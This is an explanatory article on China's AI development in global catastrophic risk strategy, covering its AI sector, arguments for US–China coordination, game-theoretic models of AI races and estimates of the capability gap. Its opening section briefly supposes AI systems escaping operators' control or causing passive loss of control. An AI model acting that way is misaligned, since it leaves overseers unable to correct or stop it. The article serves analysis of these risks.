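# China's AI development and deployment as a factor in global catastrophic risk strategy

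## How China came into thinking about catastrophic risk

China's work on artificial intelligence (AI) matters to people trying to prevent global catastrophes. China is the second country whose companies can build AI close to the best in the world, and it supplies most of the strongest models that anyone can download. It has nuclear weapons, and no worldwide limit on AI could hold without its government's consent. Analysts disagree about how much weight to give China in their plans. Some want to slow its AI development, some want to work with it, and a few want to do both.

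A global catastrophic risk is a risk of harm on a world scale, up to the death of most people or the permanent loss of humanity's prospects. Definitions differ on how much harm qualifies. Baum (2009), reviewing Bostrom and Cirkovic's 2008 collection *Global Catastrophic Risks*, gives their rough threshold as 10 million deaths or $10 trillion in damage, which both world wars would pass. In 2022 the US Congress adopted a looser definition, covering events that could "significantly harm or set back human civilization" (govinfo, *Title 6—Domestic Security*), and reserved the term "existential risk" for human extinction. It listed emerging technologies among the threats, along with pandemics, nuclear war and asteroids.

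AI could cause such a catastrophe in several ways. One is loss of control, in which an AI system acts against its operators' wishes and they cannot stop or correct it. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) also describes a passive version, in which people rely on AI for so many decisions that they gradually lose control. Attackers could misuse AI to break into computer networks or make biological weapons. AI could help start or widen a war between great powers. It could also let a small group rule permanently, because the group might no longer need the soldiers and officials whose refusal to cooperate has toppled governments in the past.

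China's role differs with each route to catastrophe. An AI system that escaped human control would be dangerous wherever it was developed, so the care Chinese engineers take matters to people in other countries. Lasting rule by a small group could begin in any country with strong AI, including the United States.

### Frontier models, open weights and compute

A frontier model is an AI model whose general capabilities are at or near the highest yet reached. Developers first train it on very large amounts of data, from which it learns general patterns, and then refine its skills and behaviour in post-training. Bengio and colleagues put the cost of a leading model at hundreds of millions of dollars, which limits how many developers can build one. Gul (2026), in *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*, describes the American frontier as largely a contest among Anthropic,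 OpenAI and Google. People who study catastrophic risk watch frontier models because dangerous new abilities tend to appear in them first.

A model's weights are the numbers, learned in training, that it uses to turn inputs into outputs. The developer of a closed model keeps the weights on its own servers, where it can watch for abuse, refuse requests and fix faults. With an open-weight model, anyone can download, run and alter the weights. This gives researchers without much money something to study and build on, and lets a hospital, for example, keep patient data on its own machines. But Bengio and colleagues stress that users can remove the safeguards with further training, and that the developer cannot recall a release. Websites can delete their copies, which stops casual abusers, but anyone who saved the file still has it. One way to judge a release is by its marginal risk, the danger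 it adds to what existing models and other technologies already pose. These additions can accumulate, so a series of releases may do serious harm even if each one looked acceptable.

Compute, the computing power needed to train and run AI, comes mostly from specialised chips in large data centres. More compute in training generally produces a better model, and a model generally gives better answers when it has more compute to work through intermediate steps. A government can block the sale of chips because they are physical goods, whereas a model's weights are files that anyone can copy. A developer short of chips can save some compute through distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one.

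### China's AI sector

Dozens of Chinese companies have their own families of models, and according to Gul they compete as fiercely with one another as with anyone abroad. DeepSeek began as a side project at a hedge fund. Few people outside China had heard of it before early 2025, when its sudden fame wiped $1 trillion off US technology stocks. *DeepSeek Raises $12B+, Manus Lands $500M After Its Meta Split* (Peng, 2026) reports that by October 2026 it was raising at least $12 billion with the backing of Tencent, a Chinese internet giant. The e-commerce group Alibaba makes the Qwen models, most of them open-weight. Z.ai, formerly Zhipu, came out of Tsinghua University in Beijing. ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, makes Seedance, one of the most capable AI video generators.

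Moonshot AI, the Beijing start-up that makes the Kimi models, released Kimi K3 in July 2026. It was the largest open model up to that time, and Moonshot promised performance close to that of Anthropic's Fable 5. *China's Moonshot, Z.AI, and DeepSeek are challenging U.S. AI labs* (2026) rates Fable 5 as perhaps the most powerful public model at the time.

New AI developers can also come from unexpected industries. Xiaomi, a maker of consumer goods, released its first MiMo models in 2025. Within a year, by Gul's account, they handled nearly a fifth of the traffic on OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models. That figure covers only one marketplace, so it is a poor measure of worldwide use, but it does support Gul's larger point that China would stay near the frontier even if one or two companies had serious setbacks. A plan that depends on persuading or stopping one Chinese company is therefore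 weak.

These companies are short of chips because US-led export controls bar them from buying the most advanced ones. Chang (2026) reported in June, in *Zhipu, DeepSeek push China’s trillion-parameter AI frontier amid US clampdown*, that they have kept building very large models anyway and compete hard on price. In the same month, the food-delivery company Meituan released LongCat 2.0, which it had trained entirely on Chinese chips. So a competitive model is possible without hardware from Nvidia, the leading American chip designer. The release doesn't show how much extra the training cost or whether Chinese factories could supply many such projects at once.

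Several parts of the Chinese state are involved in AI development and safety. The State Council, China's cabinet, issued a plan in 2017 for the country to lead the world in AI by 2030. 80,000 Hours' *China-related AI safety and governance*, a guide for people who might work in the field, highlights the Ministry of Science and Technology, which has an expert committee on AI governance, and the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology, which oversees a research academy. The Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory publishes research on the safety of frontier systems. The Beijing Academy of AI promotes international exchange on AI safety, although the US government restricts trade with it, claiming that it sought advanced technology for military purposes. Nearly all Chinese universities and think tanks have some tie to the government, so Chinese academics may be able to reach senior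 officials more easily than American academics can.

### The argument for coordination

80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that gives career advice, is also where the case for specialising in China took shape. It helped start effective altruism, a movement that uses evidence and reason to look for the most effective ways to do good. Todd and Tse (2018) wrote *Improving Sino-Western coordination on global catastrophic risks and other key problems* for that movement in the months after the State Council's plan. The guide, now titled *Improving China-Western coordination on global catastrophic risks*, ranked China third among the countries likely to shape transformative AI, behind the US and the UK, and included the UK only because the AI company DeepMind had its headquarters there. AI was one of several reasons for focusing on China, which was also a nuclear power and North Korea's largest trading partner.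 Nearly a fifth of the world's people lived there, which made it central to any pandemic.

Todd and Tse thought the effective altruism movement needed at least ten people with real knowledge of China, about four of them focused on AI. But they did not want to spread effective altruism there, because a bad first impression would last for years and an organisation on a government blacklist might never get off it. Translation could also cause problems, since one possible Chinese rendering of "existential risk" was very close to the name of a computer game.

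In a 2019 talk, Tse named accidents, misuse and racing as the three dangers on which China and the West could coordinate. When asked about capabilities, he said China was "nowhere near the U.S." overall. The early case for paying attention to China therefore depended on a forecast of its future importance, which has been largely accurate.

80,000 Hours set out the fuller argument in its career review, which first appeared in February 2022. The review starts from the idea that lowering the risk of extinction from AI is a global public good, meaning that everyone benefits no matter who provides it. Suppose a precaution would set a country back 30 units of progress and spare the world 100 units of expected harm. If the country has a fifth of the world's people, it gets 20 units of that benefit, so it will refuse, even though the world as a whole would gain 70. Every large country has the same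 incentive, so the world ends up with too little safety. Countries have provided such goods before, for instance by protecting the ozone layer.

80,000 Hours considers AI a harder problem than ozone because AI also brings large advantages, which companies and governments may want to have first. Competitors who fear losing may then cut corners on safety. Tse gave an example from a single industry. Before one of Uber's self-driving cars crashed in 2018, engineers had switched off its emergency braking because they feared its sensitivity would make them look bad beside their rivals. This kind of pressure doesn't require a foreign competitor, which is relevant when people blame a race on China.

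In its footnotes, 80,000 Hours qualifies the claim that competition leads to carelessness in two ways. Being second can be an advantage, because the follower learns from the leader's research for free. Drug companies also gain from being first, but regulation, legal liability and market pressure can keep them from racing to the bottom on safety. Whether competition leads to carelessness therefore depends on which rules bind the competitors, and there are few such rules between countries.

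The remaining step in the argument is that the US and China will not coordinate unless people work at it. 80,000 Hours cites power transition theory, which holds that conflict becomes more likely when a dissatisfied challenger catches up with a dominant state, and the two governments' different ideas about values and legitimate uses of technology. It concedes that scholars dispute how far either explains US–China relations. It estimates that fewer than 100 people worldwide were working full-time on China–Western coordination over AI, so each additional person could make a large difference. The estimate is rough. It relies on an October 2021 count at two organisations, where three of 60 staff worked on China, and the field has grown since.

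The authors think a person who follows their advice will typically have "little impact", but they recommend the path because the rare success could matter enormously. The person will make a large difference only if four conditions hold: they are in a position to influence a key decision, they have the judgement to push it the right way, AI turns out to have very large effects, and the coordination problem can be solved but would not resolve itself. If each condition independently had a 50% chance of holding, all four would hold one time in sixteen.

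80,000 Hours also warns that someone who acts alone in a delicate area can set back everyone else's work, and that a safety researcher who joins a Chinese AI company might mainly help it move faster. The technology could also be abused, since much of AI serves both civilian and military or repressive purposes, and a useful compromise between governments might make harmful ones easier to reach. 80,000 Hours has no general answer to this and asks readers to judge case by case. Time spent in China may also keep a Westerner from getting a security clearance later.

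### Four ways in which China can matter

The career review treats China mostly as a partner that Western researchers might win over. That is one of four roles, and a person can accept one while doubting the others.

China can matter as a rival that makes others hurry. American developers who believe that a Chinese competitor is close behind may test less and release sooner. ABC News' *A global AI safety strategy depends on US-China cooperation* (2026) reports that President Trump has resisted stronger regulation on the ground that it could let China eclipse America. China can raise the risk this way without building anything dangerous, because the hurry comes from beliefs about the capability gap, which may be wrong.

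China supplies strong AI models to people around the world. These models are gaining ground abroad as companies, some of them American, turn to open alternatives, according to Yicai Global's *Chinese AI Models Gain Ground Overseas as Open Source Challenges US Rivals* (2026). The danger from this supply depends on what the models can do and how easily users can remove the safeguards, and it would be the same even if American companies felt no competitive pressure.

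China also uses AI in its economy, government and armed forces. Gul finds China more concerned with practical applications than with a leap to artificial general intelligence. That doesn't guarantee safety, because an army that relied on AI to interpret an enemy's movements could blunder into war even if its model were well behind the frontier.

Finally, any agreement to limit AI worldwide would have to include China, since a country able to build near the frontier could undo the limit by staying out. In *Can China and the U.S. Work Together on Preventing Human Extinction?*, Wong (2026) argues that the Chinese and U.S. governments share a strong interest here because a misaligned system (one whose behaviour conflicts with human intentions) could threaten both. He suggests starting with joint risk assessment and coordination against malicious users.

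These roles can imply opposite policies. Chip controls may hold back a rival and so ease the pressure on American developers, but they also give Beijing a grievance to bring to any negotiation. The US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, wants more American open-source models to counter China's. That could shrink China's share of the supply but add to the total number of models whose weights nobody can withdraw.

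Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, ran into the same difficulty in September 2026. In an essay calling for slower AI development, he wanted the US to keep its chip restrictions and slow China's progress, but wrote that "global pacing will require cooperation with China". China's foreign ministry complained of "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition", ABC News reports, and the state-run *Global Times* called his remarks a Cold War playbook. His two demands can both be met only if Beijing will bargain with a government that is trying to hold it back. Beijing is willing to do so to some extent, since it agreed with the US later that month to set up a line of communication for serious AI incidents.

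## Models of a race between two developers

The worry about China as a rival depends on the claim that a developer takes less care when it fears being overtaken. Economists, philosophers and political scientists have examined this claim with game theory, the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what others choose. They look for an equilibrium, a set of choices in which no player could do better by changing only its own. The models are much simpler than the real contest between American and Chinese companies, but they are useful because an author has to state exactly what the players want and know, and readers can check which of those assumptions the conclusion depends on.

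### A leader, a follower and a safety level

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a fixed capability and picks a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's safety level is the probability that its AI works as intended. If the AI doesn't, it causes a disaster that affects every team.

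A team's payoff is 1 if it wins safely, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if a rival wins safely, where e is the team's "enmity" towards the rival. A team with e = 0 doesn't care who wins, while one with e = 1 considers a rival's safe win as bad as a disaster.

Take two teams that know each other's capabilities, and call the leader's advantage D. Suppose the leader chooses safety level s. The trailing team can accept defeat, which is worth s(1 − e) to it: the chance that the leader avoids disaster, multiplied by the value of a rival's safe win. Or it can undercut the leader by setting its own safety just below s − D. It then wins, with a payoff of almost s − D. Undercutting pays when

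s − D > s(1 − e), which simplifies to s > D/e.

The leader wants as much safety as it can have without losing, so it picks the smaller of 1 and D/e.

With a lead of 0.3 and an enmity of 1, the leader's safety is 0.3, which means a 70% chance of disaster. If the leader chose a safety level of 0.5 instead, the trailing team would get nothing by accepting defeat and about 0.2 by undercutting the leader on safety, so it would undercut. Halving the enmity or doubling the lead raises the leader's safety to 0.6. Once the lead is as large as the enmity, the leader can choose complete safety without being undercut.

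Armstrong and colleagues give the same formula but don't say how the trailing team behaves. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) derives the formula as a special case of a broader model, in which the trailing team sets its safety at (1 − e) times the leader's. With a lead of 0.3 and an enmity of 0.5, the leader's safety is 0.6 and the trailing team's is 0.3. This makes their scores equal, so the leader would lose if it became any more careful. Since only the winner's AI ever runs, the trailing team's low safety raises the risk by making the leader less careful.

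Armstrong and colleagues also varied the number of teams and what the teams know. Their formulas give the following chances of disaster when enmity is 1 and each team's capability is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 2.

| What each team knows | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| No capabilities, not even its own | 0% | 60% |
| Only its own capability | 33% | 67% |
| Every team's capability | 42% | 67% |

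Extra teams usually add danger because they make a close rival more likely. An exception occurs when each team knows only its own capability and capability matters much more than risk-taking. In that case, only weak teams take risks, and a weak team rarely wins against many others.

Ignorance about capabilities reduces the danger because a team that may already be ahead could spoil its own win by taking risks. Armstrong and colleagues conclude that information raises the danger, but their results don't always support this. When enmity is low and cutting safety gives a large advantage, the race can be safer if teams know every team's capability than if each knows only its own.

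### Prisoner's dilemma or stag hunt

A government may have to choose simply whether to rush, rather than choose a level of safety. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) models this choice for two countries developing artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can replace human thinking in most or all economic and military tasks. The country that builds AGI first receives A, and the other receives B. If both make the same choice, each has a 50% chance of being first. If only one accelerates, the other's chance drops to x. If either accelerates, both lose c because of the added danger. A country that accelerates alone therefore gains (0.5 − x)(A − B) and loses c.

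The illustrative values A = 10, B = 2 and x = 0.25, with which accelerating alone gains 2, show how much depends on c. If c is 1, the payoffs are as follows, with the American one first.

| | China is careful | China accelerates |
|---|---|---|
| **US is careful** | 6, 6 | 3, 7 |
| **US accelerates** | 7, 3 | 5, 5 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma. The US does better by accelerating whatever China does, since it gets 7 rather than 6 if China does not accelerate and 5 rather than 3 if China does. China is in the same position, so both accelerate and get 5 each, although each would get 6 if neither did. The next case raises c to 3 and keeps everything else the same.

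| | China is careful | China accelerates |
|---|---|---|
| **US is careful** | 6, 6 | 1, 5 |
| **US accelerates** | 5, 1 | 3, 3 |

This game is a stag hunt, named after hunters who can catch a stag only together but may each settle for a hare if they doubt the others. If both countries are careful, neither gains by accelerating, because its payoff would fall from 6 to 5. The obstacle to joint care is distrust, because a country that is careful while the other accelerates gets 1 instead of the 3 it would get by accelerating too. Joint acceleration is therefore also an equilibrium.

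The prisoner's dilemma fits if both Washington and Beijing believe that coming first is worth far more than coming second, that rushing strongly affects who comes first, and that the added danger is small by comparison. The stag hunt fits if both think the danger outweighs the gain from rushing. To reach the good outcome, each must also know that the other sees it this way, and Abraham and colleagues add that each needs a way to verify what the other does. Persuading only one side of the danger is not enough. If the US sees a prisoner's dilemma and China sees a stag hunt, the US will accelerate regardless, and China's best reply is to accelerate too.

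Abraham and colleagues also let the countries choose again in every round until someone builds AGI. Each country can then threaten to accelerate permanently if the other accelerates once. The threat works best when AGI is unlikely to arrive in any given round and careful development brings large benefits in the meantime. As arrival becomes more likely, the countries' incentives return to those of the one-off game. A bargain matters most at that point, but one that depends on future punishment also becomes harder to keep.

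Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue that the race is a trust dilemma, which has the structure of a stag hunt. People who want the US to race usually assume that superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability, would bring a decisive military advantage and that states care most about survival. Katzke and Futerman argue that, on those assumptions, a race would raise the risks of war between great powers and of losing control of the AI, so a state that wants to survive should prefer mutual restraint. The weak point is that a government can believe in the advantage and doubt the danger. *GT-HarmBench* (2026), a benchmark of how AI models behave in such games, treats capability races as prisoner's dilemmas and the adoption of safe practices as a stag hunt. This suggests that both models may be partly right, since two countries could be in both games at once.

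How bad would a disaster have to seem before restraint became rational? Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, dropped the assumption that disaster is no worse than a rival's complete victory. In their model two states either race, with a 15% risk of catastrophe if they win, or pause for maximum safety, which lowers their chance of winning. Suppose the two are level, the winner takes everything and both are fairly sure what building superintelligence requires. Their formulas then give three ranges:

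- If a disaster is less than about 1.6 times as bad as a safe win is good, both race.
- Between 1.6 and 8.9 times, they are in a stag hunt.
- Above 8.9 times, each would pause even if the other raced.

A large lead can also produce what Roussel and colleagues call "subversion", in which the leader pauses because it will probably win anyway, and the follower races because the pause gives it an opening.

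They also argue that governments increasingly see loss of control as harmful, which would make restraint more likely. They rely mainly on open letters, polls of Americans, an executive order by President Biden and the international AI summits. These are weak evidence of what Chinese leaders think. Two of the seven authors work for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban on superintelligence.

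Restraint can also emerge in a race without a finishing line. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that continuously adjust their speed while safety knowledge advances at a fixed pace. Disaster becomes possible only when the leading firm moves ahead of safety knowledge. The paper studies simple equilibria, in which firms respond to the current state of play. If the risk of disaster is low, racing is the only such equilibrium. If the risk is high, racing throughout is no longer an equilibrium, but keeping pace with safety knowledge still is. At intermediate risk, either can happen. For example, suppose a firm's own progress raises its profits at a rate of 2, its rival's progress lowers them at a rate of 1, and safety knowledge advances at half the top speed of development. If the risk is constant once a firm moves ahead of safety knowledge, it counts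 as low below 0.5 per unit of time and high above 1.

Fudenberg and Koh built the model for companies but think it might apply to the US and China. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) also finds that adding shared risks that build up over time can create conditions for cooperation. Because different set-ups agree, it is fairly secure that a large shared danger can restrain rivals who care only about themselves, but only if they recognise the danger in time.

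### What rivals know about each other

Armstrong and colleagues assume that the team with the highest score always wins, but Emery-Xu and colleagues include luck. In their model, a country's chance of winning depends on its lead in performance and on how "decisive" the race is, meaning how much a small lead improves the odds. When countries learn each other's capabilities, those that are far apart compete less, while those that are close cut safety sharply. The second effect outweighs the first only in very decisive races. In one of their examples, the race is safer with capabilities public than with them private if decisiveness is below 6. At that value, a country with a performance lead of 0.1 wins about 65% of the time.

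Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate this with cases from the Cold War. In one, secrecy made things worse. In the late 1950s the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted about his missile factories, and the US Air Force privately believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead. The US built missiles quickly, then learned in 1961 that it had 40 long-range missiles to the Soviet Union's four. In contrast, the 1957 launch of the satellite Sputnik showed publicly that the Soviet Union was slightly ahead in space, and the US rushed to catch up. These cases show that the mechanisms are plausible, but the researchers chose them to illustrate the model, and each has other possible explanations.

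In both of these models, information means knowledge of a rival's capabilities, and each side chooses its safety level once. Information about a rival's actions can have a different effect, because the other side can respond to it. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, each firm limits its pace because it expects that cheating would lead its rival to race. A firm that can hide its newest models for a while gains more from cheating, since it can build a bigger lead before its rival reacts. At moderate levels of risk, the firms continue to hold back only if this delay is short enough.

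Faster detection doesn't always help, though. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can stop permanently. Each would prefer to stop if the other did, but may suspect that its rival never will. With little trust, both race until disaster occurs. With moderate trust, somewhat faster detection gives each firm a reason to keep going until it has proof that the other has stopped. Stopping immediately becomes stable again only when detection is faster still.

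The models' conclusions about information therefore differ partly because the models cover different kinds of it. News that a Chinese lab had nearly caught up could make a decisive race more dangerous, while reliable news that the lab had paused could help end it. The two kinds are hard to separate in practice, because an inspector who confirms a pause may also learn how good the lab's models are.

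### When safer technology doesn't make a safer race

Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022) found in a draft paper, *Safety Not Guaranteed*, that progress in safety research can raise the risk of disaster. In their model, two states gain knowledge of a dangerous technology over time. In each period, a state can wait, deploy a modest version that it understands well, or deploy the most powerful version it can build. The powerful version gives a better chance of winning but also a greater chance of disaster. A state that masters the technology completely can use it without risk.

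Making the powerful version a little safer reduces the danger of each use, but states may then use it when they would previously have waited, an effect called risk compensation. In one example with an enmity of 0.3, both states always deploy their most powerful version if the chance of disaster from each attempt is below about 17%. Slightly above 17%, there is an equilibrium in which the trailing state holds back. A safety improvement that lowers the risk per attempt from just above 17% to just below it therefore makes an eventual disaster more likely. Larger improvements can still help, and once both states always deploy their most powerful version, any further improvement makes an eventual disaster less likely.

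Risk compensation is less of a problem between bitter enemies, who would deploy the powerful version anyway. In the model, the case for sharing safety research is therefore stronger if relations between the US and China are very hostile, while sharing a small advance could backfire between milder rivals. Stafford and colleagues suggest sometimes withholding results until researchers can reduce the danger substantially.

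In Fudenberg and Koh's *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, faster safety progress favours restraint because it raises the speed at which firms can develop without risk, so they give up less by not racing. Even very fast safety progress doesn't rule out a race, however, because each firm may still race if it expects the other to. Stafford and colleagues reach a different result because safety in their model makes a reckless act less dangerous.

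In Stafford and colleagues' model, a bigger lead can also increase the risk. When enmity is high and the trailing state has a technology good enough to win with, it may deploy before it understands the risks. Catching up would make it more careful, because it could then get the same performance more safely. When enmity is moderate or its technology is weak, the trailing state waits, and the risk rises as the gap closes. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, a wider gap always lets the leader be more careful, because the leader can keep the follower from ever switching on its own AI, whereas Stafford and colleagues give the follower a chance to act first. In both models, lower enmity never increases the risk.

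Some experimental evidence supports the worry about followers. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) had pairs of people choose repeatedly between safe and unsafe development without knowing when the race would end. People who were behind chose unsafe development more often, and the data did not support the expected difference between higher and lower levels of risk. *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026), which had AI models play the same game, sets out the payoffs. A safe choice earns 1 point in a round if the opponent is also safe and 0.6 if not. An unsafe choice earns 2.4 or 2 respectively, and the player who is ahead at the end wins 100. Each unsafe choice also adds to a risk that the player bears alone, so the experiment doesn't show how a government would treat a danger to its whole population.

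### How far the assumptions fit the US and China

The assumption of a single winner fits a technology that gives its first developer a lasting advantage much better than it fits a market where several companies sell similar models. Abraham and colleagues acknowledge that coming second may have advantages, and that China may care more about spreading AI through its economy than about building the first AGI. Both possibilities would shrink the gap between A and B and make the prisoner's dilemma less likely. The case for restraint doesn't depend on a single winner, since the firms in Fudenberg and Koh's model keep earning profits side by side.

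Most of the models also have a single disaster that ends the game for everyone. This fits an AI that escapes human control better than a series of cyberattacks or a military accident that mainly hurts the country responsible. Stafford and colleagues tried a version in which only the state that deploys the technology suffers, and found the same main results. But the loser of a race may still build its own dangerous system. Emery-Xu and colleagues found that the more the loser's choices affect the overall risk, the less careful both sides become, since each gets only part of the benefit of its own care.

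Treating each country as one player is harder to defend. Roussel and colleagues point out that American presidents face elections every four years, which can favour short-term decisions over the country's long-term interest. China's AI companies compete with one another as well as with American ones, so a model with many teams may describe the race better than a model with two. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models three competing labs during the period between AI that automates machine-learning engineering and AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. In the model, this period lasts 18 months if the labs race, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. A shared rule on how much compute goes into research would lengthen it to 69 months and reduce the chance to 4.1%.

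Gan finds that competition for commercial leadership explains most of this difference. Gan also finds that restraint by one lab achieves much less than a rule for all labs, because the lab's rivals slow down only partway. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six American companies signed in September 2026, has little effect on speed in the model because it sets no speed limit. A stricter accord would still leave out Chinese developers. If every lab published its findings immediately, the race would slow to the coordinated pace, since nobody could get ahead. China's open-weight releases only loosely resemble this, because downloading a model's weights doesn't reveal all the research behind it.

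Nearly all these models also assume that safety work slows development. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) describes unsafe development of AGI as faster and easier than safe development. The assumption is plausible for long tests before a release. But Abraham and colleagues note that rushing could cause small accidents and a public backlash that stalls progress. Some safety work may also make a product more reliable and so easier to sell. Where that is true, a developer has a selfish reason to do the work and no reason to stop because of a Chinese competitor.

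The models show that it would be useful to know how close China's developers are, how much its leaders would mind a safe American victory, how dangerous they think AI is and how quickly each side could detect a change in the other's behaviour, but they don't provide this information. Gan's 18 months and 75% come from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, and Gan chose another parameter to make the labs race at the assumed speed. Roussel and colleagues base their 15% on surveys of researchers. Even a good measurement of the lead in months would not give a value for D, which is in units of safety. Converting months into units of safety would require knowing how much time a developer saves by cutting a given amount of safety, and none of these papers estimates that for a Chinese or an American company.

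## How far Chinese models trail American ones

In some models of AI races, a race is more dangerous when the follower is close, and analysts disagree about how close China is. Their 2026 estimates of the gap ranged from a few weeks to eleven months, sometimes for the same Chinese model. Most of the disagreement comes from how they measure the gap and which tests they use.

### Counting a gap in months

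A capability gap is the time between an American model reaching a level of ability and a Chinese model matching it. Calculating one requires release dates and a score that covers both countries' models. One such score is the Epoch Capabilities Index, which the research group Epoch AI produces by combining results from many benchmarks (standard tests of AI models).

A Chinese and an American model rarely have exactly the same score, so an analyst measuring the lag has to choose a starting point. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, by the pseudonymous analyst scaling01 (2026), describes the options. Counting from the American model that scores just above the Chinese one gives a shorter gap, and counting from the one just below gives a longer gap. An analyst can also fit a trend line to each country's best models and measure the time between the lines. This smooths out irregular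 release dates but can hide a real change of pace.

Moonshot released Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026. scaling01 estimated its Epoch score at 155.5, between the scores of OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex, released on 5 February, and GPT-5.4 Pro, released on 5 March. The table also gives results on another index, from the testing firm Artificial Analysis.

| How scaling01 counted | Gap in months |
|---|---|
| Epoch index, from the next American model above | 4.4 |
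| Epoch index, from the next American model below | 5.3 |
| Epoch index, between trend lines | 6.1 |
| Epoch index, until a Chinese model matches Mythos Preview | 11 (forecast) |
| Artificial Analysis index, from the models above and below | 1.2 to 1.6 |
| Artificial Analysis index, between trend lines | 2.9 |

The 11-month figure is a forecast. It runs from April 2026, when Anthropic launched its Mythos Preview model, to March 2027, when the Chinese trend line reaches that model's score. The other figures measure how much earlier American models were at K3's level. If the forecast is right, the gap measured this second way will also be 11 months by March 2027, about twice what it was in July 2026. But the forecast is uncertain, with a 90% range of about 9 to 14 months, and separate trend lines for Moonshot and its rival Z.ai both give less than nine.

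K3's score is uncertain too, because scaling01 estimated it from a few early results. Its 90% range is 153.9 to 158.2. Epoch AI finds that the best score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, so the range covers nearly four months of progress, which is almost as long as the gap.

### The main measurements before Kimi K3

Epoch AI has the longest record, with data up to December 2025. In that record, every model at the frontier since 2023 was American, and Chinese models trailed by seven months on average. The gap ranged from four to 14 months, so the average is a poor guide to the gap at any particular time.

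Epoch also compared open-weight models with closed ones. *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months* (Edwards and Emberson, 2026) puts the average lag since January 2026 at four months, up from three in Epoch's October 2025 analysis. The average score gap was 8 points, which would take the frontier nearly seven months to gain at its usual pace. The four-month and seven-month figures are compatible because the frontier moves in jumps, and just after a jump the leader can be many points ahead of a model whose level it passed only a few months earlier.

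In an evaluation published in May, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) found that DeepSeek V4 Pro was the most capable Chinese model it had tested, but was about eight months behind the frontier. The evaluation used nine benchmarks covering cybersecurity, software engineering, natural sciences, abstract reasoning and mathematics. Two were not public: PortBench, CAISI's own test of whether a model can rewrite a program in another programming language, and a restricted set of puzzles from ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract reasoning.

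V4's overall score was close to that of OpenAI's GPT-5, which was then about eight months old. DeepSeek's own results suggested a gap of only two months. V4 also cost less to run than the most comparable American model on five of the seven benchmarks where CAISI compared costs.

Stanford University's 2026 AI Index, by contrast, found that the best American model led the best Chinese one by 2.7%, according to The Next Web's *Stanford's AI Index finds China has nearly closed the performance gap* (2026). The figure comes from Arena, a public leaderboard where people vote for whichever of two models' answers they prefer. In March 2026, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 was rated 1,503 and ByteDance's Dola-Seed-2.0-Preview was rated 1,464.

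The 2.7% is the 39-point difference divided by 1,464, and it means very little because such ratings have no natural zero. Adding 1,000 points to every model's rating would fit the same votes equally well and cut the "gap" to 1.6%. The Next Web contrasts the 2.7% with a gap of 17.5 to 31.6 percentage points in May 2023, but that range comes from scores on several benchmarks, so the two figures measure different things. The ratings do show that voters found the leading models hard to tell apart.

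### How the gap can be both "nearly closed" and eight months

An Arena lead is easier to understand as a win rate. Under the usual formula for such ratings, a model that leads by D points should win a share of votes equal to

1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400)).

With D = 39 this is 0.556, so voters would choose the American model about 56 times in 100.

CAISI's scale measures success at tasks. It uses item response theory, a method from exam design, which treats models as students and tasks as questions. Each model has an ability θ and each task a difficulty δ, and the model's chance of solving the task is

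1 / (1 + e^(−(θ − δ))).

A difference in ability therefore multiplies the odds of success (the chance of success divided by the chance of failure) by the same factor on every task. CAISI converts ability into points, and every 200 points triples the odds. OpenAI's GPT-5.5, the strongest model in the comparison, scored 1,260 and V4 scored 800. The 460-point difference multiplies the odds by 3^(460/200), or about 12.5. CAISI's later reports describe the scale as a tenfold increase in the odds for every 400 points, which gives a factor of about 14.

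What a factor of 12.5 means in practice depends on how hard the task is.

| V4's chance of solving a task | GPT-5.5's chance |
|---|---|
| 95% | 99.6% |
| 50% | 93% |
| 10% | 58% |
| 1% | 11% |

The two models perform almost equally on easy tasks, but the American model succeeds several times as often on hard ones. In CAISI's results, for example, V4 and GPT-5.5 both scored 96% on one mathematics test and scored 97% and 100%, respectively, on another, but V4 scored 44% on PortBench against GPT-5.5's 78%. The percentages differ less than a factor of 12.5 might suggest because each benchmark mixes tasks that both models can do with tasks that neither can.

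Most of what people ask a chatbot is probably easy for any leading model, so a preference vote will show a small gap even if the gap on hard problems is large. For everyday work, the gap had nearly closed by spring 2026. Measurements like CAISI's matter more for assessing the risk of catastrophic misuse, since the most dangerous uses of AI are likely to be difficult.

### The dispute over private tests

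Nobody outside CAISI can rerun PortBench, and CAISI belongs to a government competing with China. Doolpa's *NIST CAISI Evaluation Lands* (2026) reports that commenters in a popular thread on the programmers' forum Hacker News called the V4 evaluation a "hit piece" and objected to its choice of private tests. Other users posted results showing V4 at frontier level on advanced academic problems. Those results are consistent with CAISI's finding that V4 is close to the leaders in mathematics and science.

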